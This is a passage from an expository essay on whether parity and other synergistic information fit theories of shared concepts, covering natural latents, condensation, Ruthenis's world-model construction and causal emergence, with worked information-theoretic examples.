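Resampling changes more, because each redraw now has a 1 per cent chance of producing an odd string. The next redraw will probably restore even parity, but usually by changing a different bit, which leaves the string two bits from where it started. If a sweep consists of n redraws, each bit has about a 2 per cent chance of flipping per sweep, whether the string has a thousand bits or a million. After a hundred sweeps, very little of the original string is left.

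*Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives a contrasting case in which the method works well. Someone makes n noisy measurements of a stick's length, and the procedure redraws the length from the measurements and then the measurements from the length. The average drifts randomly by about 1/√n of a typical measurement error per sweep, so it takes around n sweeps to drift by one such error. Redundant information therefore lasts longer when there are more parts, but extra bits do not protect the parity constraint in this way.

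After any redraw, the string is even with probability 1−ε, whatever its parity was before. A single redraw therefore erases all information about whether the rule was broken. The individual bits, however, persist for many sweeps, so the procedure approximately conserves the arbitrary content of the string.

The result also depends on how long the process runs. The post acknowledges that a finite system eventually loses all information about its starting state if no combination of values is impossible. It therefore considers infinitely large systems, and warns that the order of the limits matters. A commenter objects that an infinite system might conserve an infinite amount of information, which would not be a summary either. An exact parity constraint is awkward for the criterion even in a finite system, because a string of n bits conserves n−1 bits forever. If violations are allowed, the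 amount conserved depends on whether the number of sweeps is small or large compared with 1/ε.

Small differences of this kind can also give two observers very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the output is unrelated to the input, but each assigns the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty.

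Parity produces the same gap between latents with less disagreement between the agents. Suppose one agent thinks the bits of a string are independent, and the other expects even parity with exceptions at a rate of one in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their distributions is 1 bit in one direction and 24 in the other. Under weak redundancy, the first agent has an empty latent and the second has the entire string, to within a tiny error. Lengthening the string widens this gap without changing either divergence. Some commenters on the post doubt that such jumps are a defect, because a little evidence can reasonably overturn a whole model. That defence is less convincing for parity, because the second agent's larger latent helps with prediction only when all but one of the bits are already known.

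### A parity that never changes

In an example from the discussion under *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, parity looks much more like temperature or energy. The post suggests that minds converge on quantities they can predict without knowing every detail of a system. In its model, a gas of colliding balls, small measurement errors grow until they ruin almost every prediction, but not predictions of conserved quantities such as energy. One commenter proposed that such quantities come from symmetries. Another replied with a system that has a very different kind of conserved quantity.

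The system is a long row of fair coins. At each time step, the "laws of physics" turn over a random set containing an even number of coins, chosen with probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of coins in the set. Turning over two coins changes the number of heads by zero or two, and any even number of coins can be split into pairs. The parity of the row, meaning whether the number of heads is odd or even, therefore never changes, although every coin keeps changing.

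At any single time, all rows are equally likely, so the coins are independent and fair. The parity then fails both conditions by a full bit, as it did for independent bits above. The commenter who gave the example concluded that being conserved can't be enough to make something a natural latent. The other commenter replied that parity behaves exactly as energy does. After enough steps, the row is equally likely to be any row with the original parity, just as a gas is equally likely to be in any state with its original energy.

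Both are right about the variables they use. If the parts are two complete snapshots of the row, one at the start and one T steps later, either snapshot determines the parity exactly, so strong redundancy holds with no error. Mediation holds approximately if the snapshots share little information beyond the parity. In a long row, the rule turns over any given coin in about a third of the steps. With heads as +1 and tails as −1, the correlation between a coin's present and next state is about 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and after T steps it is about 3⁻ᵀ. For 100 coins and ten steps, the dependence between the snapshots that parity doesn't explain is less than a ten-millionth of a bit.

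The parity is thus an excellent natural latent across widely separated times. It carries practically all the information that an early snapshot gives about a late one, which is exactly 1 bit in the limit. More generally, if a system's state splits into a component that persists and a remainder that the dynamics thoroughly scramble, Wentworth and Lorell expect the persistent component to be an approximate natural latent between distant times. They don't require any small region of the system to reveal that component. The parity doesn't mediate between snapshots one step apart, because many coins haven't yet moved.

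Unlike parity, the energy per particle in a gas passes the weak redundancy test, because an observer can estimate it from a modest sample and losing one particle hardly affects the estimate. The commenter who denied that parity is a natural latent made this point, but it depends on precision. An exact count of heads in the row would also fail the test, since one unseen coin leaves the count uncertain by one. If the row has a million coins, though, one coin almost never changes the proportion of heads to two decimal places. Rounding the count discards parity first, because parity is the count's last binary digit.

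Neither conservation nor redundancy across a system's parts therefore implies the other. A conserved quantity is redundant across complete snapshots, because each snapshot determines it, but it need not be redundant across the parts of any one snapshot. Conversely, a wall of screens might all show the same random digit and switch to a new one every minute. The digit is perfectly redundant across the screens but doesn't help an observer predict the next one. Temperature in an isolated gas at equilibrium is both conserved and redundant across the gas's parts, so the two properties are easy to confuse.

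An observer who sees the whole row of coins at once will find a single bit, the parity, that connects the distant past to the distant future. If the observer misses even one coin at the start, the others give no information about the later parity, however long the dynamics preserve it.

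## The case that missing parity is right

A theory of shared concepts only has to include concepts that different minds have a reason to share. If observers have no reason to track the parity of a row of coins, then leaving it out of the theory is correct, even if the parity is a definite fact.

### What agreement can guarantee

The translation guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell proved concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains X₁ and X₂ with a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice wants to be sure in advance that her latent will be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

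The answer rests on the theorem that any latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent that is strongly redundant across them. The exact version has a short proof. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is strongly redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given that value of Λ, which can happen only if Λ′ takes a single value there. Λ′ is therefore a function of Λ.

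The theorem tolerates small errors. If the parts still share ε bits once Λ is known, and each part leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then Λ leaves at most ε + 2δ bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε is 0. The two majorities usually match, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

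If Alice's latent is natural, it is strongly redundant, so any mediator Bob uses will determine it. Only strongly redundant latents give her this guarantee, because Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his mediator. Either one works because, once it is known, it has no uncertainty left to share with the other. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is strong redundancy.

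Now let the parts be independent fair bits. They have no dependence to explain, so Bob's latent can be a constant, which amounts to having no latent. His model still assigns every string exactly the right probability. But the parity of the bits is itself a fair bit, so it can't be a function of a constant. No theorem that starts from agreement about predictions, whether or not it uses Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, can guarantee that Bob's model contains the parity, because he can predict perfectly without it. If the bits are copies, however, any latent that explains why they match must determine the bit they share.

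A parity constraint is different, because an empty model doesn't explain why the number of ones is always even. With three or more parts, Bob can use all the parts except one as his latent, but not X₁ alone. Alice's latent must then be a function of every such selection, which is only weak redundancy, but that is enough for her guarantee. Given the value of Bob's latent, the parts vary independently, so any possible string can be turned into any other by changing one part at a time. A weakly redundant latent keeps its value at every step, because the unchanged parts determine it, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

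Under a parity constraint, Alice and Bob are certain to share a latent, but that latent is the entire string of raw data. The parity rule is not one of their latents, although both account for it by giving every odd string a probability of zero. The theorem assumes that they agree on these zero probabilities and doesn't cover how they came to agree.

People can still share the idea of parity without a guarantee. Alice can explain it in a sentence, and Bob can then compute it from the bits. The argument shows only that prediction doesn't require him to track parity. Someone betting on whether two coins match would have a different reason to track it.

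Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why real minds might tend to adopt natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with limited bandwidth that predicts one part of the world from another would tend to carry it. It is also the largest strongly redundant latent, so a system that has to cope with faulty inputs would tend to track it. They offer these as intuitive expectations, not theorems. Neither reason favors the parity of independent bits, which takes up one bit of memory without helping to predict one part from another and can't be recovered if any single input is lost.

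### What a few unknown inputs destroy

Wentworth generalizes the argument from lost inputs in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* He imagines a function that takes a million input bits and returns one output bit. A separate coin toss decides the output for each possible input. If an observer knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits, how much does the observer know about the output?

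The 50 unknown bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, each with its own coin-toss output. Very nearly half of those outputs are 1. The standard deviation of the proportion is ½ × 1/√(2⁵⁰), or 2⁻²⁶. When the probability of a 1 is ½ + d and d is small, the observer has about (2/ln 2) × d² bits of information about the output. The average value of d² is 2⁻⁵², so this comes to

(2/ln 2) × 2⁻⁵² ≈ 0.72 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits

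which is less than a millionth of a billionth of a bit. Each further unknown input halves it again.

Almost all functions with many inputs behave like this, since a function chosen at random does. With one input unknown, the known inputs still give half a bit of information on average about a random function's output, because half the time both remaining possibilities have the same output, but they give none about parity. If real observers always lack some of the inputs, they can use only the rare functions that remain informative without them, and Wentworth proposes that natural concepts are among those.

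His physical example is a gas of colliding balls, where only conserved quantities such as energy stay predictable. An observer can measure only the first few digits of a ball's position, and with each collision, later digits begin to affect where the ball goes. If each collision made an error ten times larger, a measurement accurate to 16 digits would be worthless after about 16 collisions, and one accurate to 32 digits after about 32.

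The observer's original information is preserved, but as information about the leading and later digits in combination, with almost none about either alone. Wentworth compares it to knowing that two secretly flipped coins match. On this account, synergistic information is common in a gas but unusable, because using it would require digits that nobody can measure. Even a superintelligence would have instruments of limited precision, so Wentworth expects it, like a human physicist, to measure the conserved quantities and assume as little as possible about everything else.

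### Misread bits

The post calls for a quantitative theory of insensitive functions but doesn't provide one. One available measure is noise sensitivity, or how often a function's output changes when a small share of its input bits are flipped at random. Parity is near the sensitive extreme, and majority (the value that most of the bits have) is near the insensitive one.

Suppose an observer reads n fair bits and gets each one wrong independently with probability ε. The observer gets the parity right whenever the number of errors is even. The errors are independent, so the earlier formula for the parity of independent bits gives the probability:

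½ [ 1 + (1−2ε)ⁿ ]

For 100 bits and an error rate of 1 per cent, 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.133, so the observer is right about 57 per cent of the time. For 1,000 bits, the probability of being right exceeds one half by less than one part in a billion.

Errors affect the majority much less than the parity, because a few misread bits can change the majority only when the count is close. With 100 bits and an error rate of 1 per cent, the observer gets the majority right about 94.6 per cent of the time, if a tie counts as a win for heads. Longer strings barely change this. For long strings, the true and misread tallies behave like two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 1−2ε, where ε is the error rate. They fall on opposite sides of the halfway mark with probability arccos(1−2ε)/π, which is about 6.4 per cent at an error rate of 1 per cent.

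Wentworth recalls a result that voting functions, which add up weighted inputs and check whether the total is positive, are in one sense the least sensitive to noise. But a vote can put all its weight on one input. An observer who reports only the 37th bit is right 99 per cent of the time, more often than one who reports the majority, yet that bit is useless as a summary of a random string and can't be recovered by anyone who doesn't see it. High noise sensitivity counts against parity, but low noise sensitivity isn't enough to make a function a shared concept, so it can't replace redundancy as the test.

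### When the readings are exact

Whether parity's fragility disqualifies it as a concept depends on how accurately the bits are read. If each of n bits is misread with probability ε and errors are rare, the chance of getting the parity wrong is roughly nε, the expected number of errors. An observer who misreads one bit in 10¹⁵ would get the parity of a million bits wrong about once in a billion attempts. An observer can read every coin in a row without error because each coin has only two sides, whereas no instrument can measure a ball's position to infinitely many digits.

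Digital machines get their accuracy from redundancy. Erik and colleagues illustrate abstraction with a computer, where one can ignore individual electrons and track only voltages, then ignore exact voltages and treat the chip as an idealized logical circuit. Each bit summarizes the state of many electrons, so a few stray electrons don't change it. Once abstraction produces these reliable bits, their parity is reliable too.

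The argument from insensitivity therefore rules out the parity of raw measurements, such as the last digits of the positions of gas molecules, but not the parity of highly redundant variables. A defender of the redundancy theory can fairly reply that a computer can use parity only because redundancy has first made the inputs reliable. This means the inputs must be redundant, but it leaves open whether the concepts built from them must be too.

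The argument from random functions has a separate weakness. Writing out a typical function of a million bits would take a table of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, so no mind will ever consider one. The functions that people and machines use have short descriptions, and parity's is among the shortest. Even if nearly all functions are fragile, that is little evidence about which simple ones are worth learning.

Whether a summary should keep parity also depends on what the observer wants to know. One commenter on the post proposed the information bottleneck criterion, which scores a summary by the information it gives about a chosen property, minus a penalty of β for each bit it retains about the data. If the chosen property is the parity of bits the observer can read exactly, and β is less than 1, the best summary is the parity itself, with a score of 1 − β. The same criterion would never select parity for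 predicting one independent bit from the others, because the others carry no information about it.

### What it costs to leave parity out

Even where parity would be useful, a theory might lose very little by ignoring it. Describing 100 bits as if they were independent wastes only 1 bit if their parity is fixed, but 99 bits if they are all copies of one another.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a rival theory of concepts with much the same aims as the theory of natural latents. The post *Condensation* explains that Shannon's theory of compression is about how briefly one can describe all the data, whereas condensation is about how much of a description one has to read to answer particular questions about the data.

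The post describes an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A guest asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The score is the total amount of text fetched, and lower is better. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, putting the equations in a separate notebook with both tags lowers the score, because the clerk would otherwise fetch the same material twice for a guest who asks about both subjects.

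In the probabilistic version, the questions are variables, called givens, and the notebooks are latents. The latents tagged with a given must together determine it. A notebook's length is its entropy. In the more refined "conditioned" score, its length is its entropy conditional on the notebooks that carry all of its tags plus at least one more. The clerk always fetches those notebooks along with it, so it doesn't need to repeat their contents.

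The score for a set of questions is never lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals that entropy for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that two approximately perfect condensations of the same givens approximately correspond. This is another agreement theorem, but it covers a whole system of latents, while Wentworth and Lorell's covers one latent at a time.

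Two independent bits have a perfect condensation, with one notebook for each bit and none for their parity. Parity is one of the givens only if someone adds it as a third question. The givens are then an XOR triple, X, Y and Z, in which each bit is the parity of the other two, and no perfect condensation exists.

To see why, suppose answering each question on its own takes exactly 1 bit. The notebooks tagged with X then contain only X, and the same goes for Y and Z. A notebook with two tags could contain only information that can be worked out from either of two independent bits alone, so it must be blank. That leaves a separate one-bit notebook for each question. A guest who asks all three questions therefore needs 3 bits, although the answers have only 2 bits of entropy.

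The clerk could instead put X in a notebook tagged X and Z, put Y in a notebook tagged Y and Z, and work out Z from both when anyone asks for it. The clerk would then fetch only 2 bits to answer all three questions, but would also have to fetch 2 bits for a guest who asks only for Z, even though the answer is 1 bit.

| Questions asked | Entropy of the answers | Cost with three separate notebooks | Cost when Z is worked out from X and Y |
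|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The clerk could instead work out X or Y from the other two bits. All three arrangements are equally good, and each requires the clerk to read 1 extra bit for one of the questions about a single bit. But their notebooks don't match. A notebook tagged X and Z contains X if the clerk works out Z, contains Z if the clerk works out X, and doesn't exist if the clerk works out Y. Since X and Z are independent, two clerks with equally good scores can have completely unrelated information under the same tags. Each clerk's notebooks still determine all three bits, so the clerks agree on the facts and differ only in how they divide them into concepts.

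Accepting small errors doesn't remove the problem. Suppose answering any set of questions requires reading at most δ bits more than the answers contain. Someone who knows X then has at most δ bits of uncertainty about the notebooks tagged with both X and Y, and so does someone who knows Y. Because X and Y are independent, those notebooks can hold at most 2δ bits, by the same calculation that limits strongly redundant latents. The same limit applies to the other two pairs of tags. Answering the three questions separately requires reading at least 3 bits in total. This total counts the shared notebooks more than once, but the excess is at most 6δ. Answering all three together therefore requires reading at least 3 − 6δ bits. By assumption it requires at most 2 + δ, so δ must be at least 1/7.

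Some systems can't be condensed even approximately. The general reason given in *Condensation* is that interaction information can be negative, and no notebook can have a negative length. For three variables, interaction information equals O-information, which is −1 bit for the XOR triple.

For most purposes, one could call the loss from missing parity negligible. If each of the 100 bits of an even-parity string has a separate notebook, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible sets of questions requires more bits than it should. That is the complete set, which requires 100 bits instead of 99.

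The loss is larger for anyone who knows 99 of the bits and needs the last one. Ignoring the parity rule leaves them with a 50 per cent chance of guessing a bit that the rule determines exactly. The loss also grows with the number of rules. A 100-bit string can obey fifty independent parity rules while every pair of its bits remains independent. A model that ignored those rules would use 100 bits to describe a string with 50 bits of entropy. So the loss is tolerable if such rules are few and people rarely need to fill in a missing part.

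The same extra bit appears in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, which proposes a method for learning hierarchies of abstractions. The method moves information that several variables share into a new variable and removes it from the originals. The proposal first assumes that the system has no synergistic information. When it drops that assumption and adds the parity of two independent bits as a new variable, a 2-bit system gets a 3-bit description. Neither input contains the parity, so the method can't remove it from them as it would a shared bit.

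The author tentatively suggests that synergistic information may belong to the inferred model of a system rather than to the values of its variables. A learner could then treat the rules found at one level as data for the next and look for patterns among them. This would help justify leaving a parity constraint out of the list of latents, since the model's probabilities already include it. The author warns that the idea is recent and may be flawed. It also doesn't justify leaving out the parity of independent bits, which varies from string to string and follows no rule that a model could store.

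### Whether size removes the problem

When Erik and colleagues discussed partial information decomposition with Wentworth, he said he did not consider it useful for his purposes, because it deals with small systems and he wants results that hold as the number of variables grows without limit. He also doubted that any definition of redundancy for small systems could have the properties he wants. The contradictions that arise from a single XOR triple give some support to this doubt.

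But large systems can contain synergy too, and its importance depends on how it is arranged. A single parity constraint on n bits accounts for only 1 bit of total correlation, which is a negligible fraction of n when n is large. If the bits instead form n/3 separate XOR triples, the total correlation is n/3 bits, which is one third of n at any size.

If the members of each triple are close together, grouping the bits into large chunks, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend, puts every triple inside one chunk. The chunks are then independent, so a theory about what distant parts share omits nothing. If each triple instead has one member in each of three distant chunks, any two chunks are still independent, but the three together have a total correlation of n/3 bits, and no strongly redundant latent captures any of it. This omission grows with the system, so the appeal to size works only if such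 triples rarely span distant places in nature.

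## The case that missing synergy is a fault

Thane Ruthenis, the alignment researcher who wrote *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, finds synergy in nearly every object that people have a word for, not only in puzzles about coins. When a commenter asked why he didn't build his whole hierarchy of concepts from redundancy and ignore the awkward cases, he replied that synergy seemed a "pretty major feature of reality".

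He has three main examples. A carbon atom in a dog could also belong to a cat or an elephant, so no single atom shows which animal it is part of. In a nanomachine built to atomic precision, one arm might be in the same position whether the machine is gathering material or traveling, so no small piece shows what the machine is doing. What a program computes depends on all its instructions being in the right places, and any one instruction could appear in a program that does something else.

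In each case, strong redundancy across the smallest parts fails. Wentworth agreed that strong redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions and suggested looking at small random groups of atoms instead. But a part that doesn't settle a question can still give some information about it, whereas strict synergy requires that the part give none.

### Weak evidence and no evidence

Suppose an observer takes many yes-or-no readings of an animal that is equally likely to be a dog or a cat. Each reading is "yes" with probability 0.51 for a dog and 0.49 for a cat, and the readings are independent given the animal. One reading gives about 0.0003 bits of information about the animal, but a majority vote over any 10,000 readings is right about 97.7 per cent of the time. If the observer instead had to find the parity of 10,001 independent fair bits, reading any 10,000 of them would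 give no information about the answer, and a guess would be right half the time.

The dog is a case of weak evidence. Ruthenis himself notes that an elephant fills more of a scene than a dog does, so even a small region at the edge gives a little information. He also points out that a head, a paw or a strand of DNA is enough to recognize a dog, so "dog" can't be synergistic over all of its atoms. Even the DNA need not be synergistic over its bases, because someone who knows a site where dogs and cats always differ can tell them apart from the one base there.

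A nanomachine can be strictly synergistic, but only if its designer balances it exactly. For example, a machine might have two arms, each raised half the time both when it travels and when it gathers material. The arms match during travel and differ during gathering, so their parity gives the machine's activity, but one arm alone gives no information about it. If an arm is instead raised 60 per cent of the time during travel and 40 per cent during gathering, that arm alone gives 0.029 bits, assuming the two activities are equally common.

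Part of a program can reveal something about what the whole program does, or nothing at all. Take a program of twenty instructions, each of which either keeps a bit or flips it. The program returns its input if the number of flips is even and the opposite if it is odd. If all such programs are equally likely, knowing nineteen of the instructions gives no information about which of the two functions the program computes. But in the programs people usually write, one call to a sine function is good evidence that the program isn't just sorting names.

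### Building concepts from synergistic variables

In *Research Agenda*, a post from September 2025, Ruthenis proposes compressing a large body of data into a world model that people could read much as they read a complicated computer program. Good compression stores nothing twice, so the procedure has to move shared information into separate variables, which are the raw material for concepts. He calls this part of the project a "constructive" version of partial information decomposition because it has to produce actual variables, while the decomposition only assigns amounts of information.

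His definition of a synergistic variable needs no outside target. For a set of variables X, it is the variable s that solves this problem:

maximize I(X;s), subject to I(X′;s) = 0 for every proper subset X′ of X

So s is as informative as possible about the whole set and independent of every smaller selection from it. For two independent fair bits, s is their parity. The construction then has five steps:

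1. Find the synergistic variable of every group of the original variables. For a group of one, this is the variable itself.
2. Put all of these into one pool, and from now on treat them like any other variables.
3. For every group of variables in the pool, create a new variable that contains the information all its members share.
4. Whatever a large group shares, any smaller group inside it shares too. Remove that information from the smaller group's variable.
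5. Delete any variable that is now empty, and rank the rest so that more widely shared information is higher.

In a small example, three objects each consist of two fair bits. The bits are random except that all three pairs have the same parity, L. No single bit gives any information about L. Step 1 computes the parity of each object's bits, and step 3 finds that the three parities are equal. L is therefore synergistic over the bits of each object and redundant across the objects.

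Ruthenis claims that concepts in general have this form. For example, the function that several programs compute is synergistic over each program's instructions and redundant across the programs. Similarly, what makes an animal a dog is redundant across its skull, DNA and bark, each of which is synergistic over smaller components.

In the small system, however, an observer who already treats each object as one part doesn't need the synergy steps. Each object determines L, and the objects are independent given L, so L is an exact natural latent. The construction's advantage is that it can start from the six separate bits and identify which ones to group. It also finds other groupings, because the first bits of any two objects have the same parity as their second bits.

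Ruthenis supports the general claim by arguing that irrelevant components drop out as a concept forms. If descriptions of dogs included nearby rocks, the rocks would drop out because they vary from case to case, so every component that remains must be necessary. But a necessary component can still be informative by itself. The total of two dice depends on both, yet one die gives 0.69 bits of information about the total. Ruthenis acknowledges that a concept could depend on what each component contributes separately, but finds this less intuitive.

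He also suggests that a dog's head and its DNA become informative about each other only once the observer knows it is an ordinary animal, since a statue or an engineered chimera could have the head without the DNA. As with the two matching coins, this is true only if mismatches are as common as matches. Suppose instead that heads and DNA come only in dog and cat varieties, equally often, and disagree one time in a hundred. The head then gives 0.92 bits about the DNA before the observer knows whether the animal is ordinary, and knowing this adds only 0.08 bits.

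Another of Ruthenis's examples doesn't meet his own definition. In a picture of 100 by 100 cells, eight adjacent cells are lit and the rest are dark. He treats the shape of the lit patch as synergistic information, meaning that any given subset of cells reveals approximately nothing about it. A single cell reveals almost nothing about the shape, but the left half of the picture contains the complete shape nearly half the time. Also, because exactly eight cells are always lit, any 9,999 cells determine the last one. A variable independent of those 9,999 cells would therefore be independent of the whole picture, so the synergistic variable over all the cells is a constant.

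By the same reasoning, the synergistic variable of any set can't contain more information than the uncertainty that remains about any one member once the others are known. If one part of an object is fully predictable from the rest, the object as a whole has no synergistic variable except a constant. This is one reason the construction has to examine smaller groups too.

### What the construction costs

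Ruthenis admits that the construction counts some information twice, as in the 3-bit description of two independent bits. The excess grows quickly, because n independent fair bits have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, each with its own parity, and no two of these parities share any information. Steps 3 to 5 therefore remove nothing, so three bits become seven one-bit variables and ten bits become 1,023. The procedure is meant to compress data, but it makes the ten-bit description about a hundred times longer, even though independent bits have no structure to find.

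The commenter who questioned the focus on synergy proposed a remedy in which the model records that Z is computed from X and Y, so that storing Z takes no extra space. Ruthenis thought this inelegant but workable. The remedy reduces an XOR triple to 2 bits but doesn't settle which of the three variables to treat as computed, just as the clerks in the condensation example could choose different notebooks.

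He also admits that the search is impractical, because it covers every subset of the variables and then every subset of the enlarged pool. Five independent bits produce a pool of 31 variables, which has about 2.1 billion non-empty subsets. Ten bits produce a pool with about 2¹⁰²³ subsets, too many for any computer to list. A usable version would need a shortcut for choosing which subsets to examine.

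*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* raises the further difficulty that many concepts have no fixed set of components. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, a pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, so the same glider occupies different cells over time. Likewise, programs that add two bits can differ in the number and kind of their instructions. Ruthenis tried treating such things as synergistic over the whole world and found the results very clumsy.

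He would rather have a learner try different ways of representing new data until a familiar concept appears. *Research Agenda* acknowledges that this idea doesn't yet have a formal statement and is circular as it stands. To learn a concept, the learner needs many examples described in the same variables, but it must already know some concepts to describe them that way.

### One recipe, two unrelated concepts

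A theory of shared concepts also needs different observers to arrive at the same variables. The construction meets this requirement for two fair bits, where parity is the only possible answer up to relabeling, but not for variables with three values.

Let X and Y be independent, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The table compares X+Y with X+2Y, both taken modulo 3 (the remainder after division by 3). Each cell gives X+Y first and X+2Y second.

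| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| X = 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| X = 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Along any row or column, X+Y and X+2Y each take each of their three values once, so neither X nor Y alone gives any information about either sum. Each sum gives log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, about the pair. This is the maximum for a synergistic variable, because such a variable has to be independent of X, and once X is known only the 1.585 bits of Y remain to be learned.

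But each of the nine cells contains a different combination of X+Y and X+2Y, so the two sums are independent. Two observers could both follow the definition and end up with concepts that share no information. One variable can't contain both sums, because together they reveal X and Y.

It is hard to see what would favor X+Y over X+2Y, or the reverse. Swapping the names of the values 1 and 2 of Y turns one into the other, so any rule that prefers one must depend on how the observer happened to name the values. The number of candidates also grows with the number of values each variable can take. Each maximal synergistic function of two such variables corresponds to a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Ignoring the names of the symbols, there are 2 of these for three values, 24 for four and 1,344 for five. Exact natural latents don't have this ambiguity,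 because by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem any two over the same parts determine each other.

Checking for redundancy earlier in the construction could settle which synergistic variable to choose. Suppose many objects each consist of an X and a Y, and that X+Y is the same in all of them while everything else is random. The sum is then the shared concept, and X+2Y varies independently from one object to the next. But step 1 selects one synergistic variable for each group before the search for shared information in step 3. If step 1 selects X+2Y for every object, the shared sum never enters the pool.

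### Emergence as synergy about the future

Researchers who study complex systems have made a separate case for synergy. They ask how a property that depends entirely on a system's parts can help predict the future in a way the parts don't. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) use partial information decomposition to answer this question in *Reconciling emergences*.

Causal emergence can be defined for features that depend on a system's present state, perhaps with some noise, and that add nothing to a prediction once the complete state is known. Such a feature is causally emergent of order k if it gives information about the system's future that no group of k or fewer parts gives on its own. A system has an emergent feature of order k exactly when its parts together have synergistic information about the future beyond what groups of that size provide. This removes the apparent paradox, because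 the feature only has to predict something that small groups of parts, taken separately, do not, and it never predicts more than the complete state does.

The simplest example from Rosas and colleagues uses parity. At each step, a system of n random bits jumps to a new random string, which has the same parity as the old one with probability γ. If γ is 0.99, the present parity gives 0.92 bits of information about the next parity, but any n−1 of the present bits give no information about the next state. They call this "causal decoupling", because the parity predicts itself without predicting any individual bit. In a second example, the parity of the present string determines the first bit of the next string, and all other bits are random. They call this "downward causation", because a property of the whole determines the state of one part.

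Real systems have too many parts for a full decomposition, so Rosas and colleagues also give a simpler test for a proposed feature V:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(each part now; V later)

Given a few assumptions about the decomposition, a positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence of order 1. Ψ can be negative even when such emergence is present, because it subtracts redundant information once for every part that has it.

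They ran the Game of Life on a grid of 225 cells, starting each time with two patterns on a collision course, and took V to be the types of pattern present. The mutual information between the types at the start and after 1,000 steps was 0.99, and Ψ was 0.58. In a simulated flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre of mass as V, Ψ was positive only when the birds avoided one another moderately. When they didn't avoid one another at all, the centre was easy to predict, but it could be predicted from so many individual birds that the test could not detect any synergy.

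Emergence of order 1 includes much more than parity. Suppose a system with a large odd number of fair bits moves at each step to a random string with the same majority. The current majority gives 1 bit of information about the next majority, while the individual bits give a total of about 0.46 bits, so Ψ is about 0.54. The majority therefore counts as emergent, although it can almost always be determined without any one of the bits. Raising the order k makes the test stricter, and the persistent parity of n bits passes it for every k up to n−1.

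Even two coins that nobody touches pass the test. Whether they match now predicts with certainty whether they will match later, and neither coin alone gives any information about that, so Ψ is 1. Yet the coins don't interact, and an observer who tracks each one separately can predict everything. The BROJA measure would give no synergy between the coins about their own future. Rosas and colleagues exclude this measure from their test, however, by assuming that replacing the target with a function of it can't increase synergy. BROJA violates this assumption, giving 0 bits of synergy when the target is the pair of coins and 1 bit when the target is their parity.

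The theory also depends on how one chooses the parts, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge. If the parity is one of the parts, as in the redescription of the two coins, it is no longer emergent. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) reply in *Greater than the parts* that this is "not a bug, but rather a feature", because a theory about parts and wholes should give different answers for different parts. That is reasonable for emergence, but less helpful for explaining shared concepts unless observers already agree on the parts.

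Another objection is that the theory is about prediction, not causation. If researchers only observe a system, a hidden influence could produce the same statistics. Mediano and colleagues answer that the formulas also apply to data from experiments that set the system's state directly, and that only the interpretation changes.

The central theorem guarantees an emergent feature but doesn't select a useful one, which is a more serious limitation for a theory of concepts. The complete state of the system is itself a feature, and it is emergent whenever any feature is. The dynamics do sometimes single out a particular feature. For example, if a system of two three-valued variables preserves X+Y and scrambles everything else, X+Y is emergent and X+2Y gives no information about the future.

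Under an older theory, which Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed in 2013, a system shows emergence when merging its small-scale states into larger ones gives a description with stronger causal connections. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) connects this theory to synergy by treating the merging, called coarse-graining, as a way to absorb synergistic dependencies among small parts into large-scale variables. For example, if an output is the XOR of two inputs, it depends on neither input alone, but replacing the inputs with their parity leaves an ordinary dependence between two variables. An observer still has to choose what to merge, and *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, reports that some choices conflict with the dynamics, because merging the states and then running the system gives a different result from running it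 first and merging afterwards.

A defender of redundancy can also treat the parity in both examples as redundant by taking complete snapshots as the parts, as with the row of coins. The parity that determines the next string's first bit is then an exact natural latent, and the parity that persists with probability 0.99 is an approximate one, with an error of about 0.08 bits. Ruthenis considered the same reply for the dog, which is recognizable in every frame of a film even though it can't be identified from any single atom. He found the reply counterintuitive and unambitious, because he thinks a great many abstractions are about robust synergistic information.

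## Secret sharing and redundancy across groups of parts

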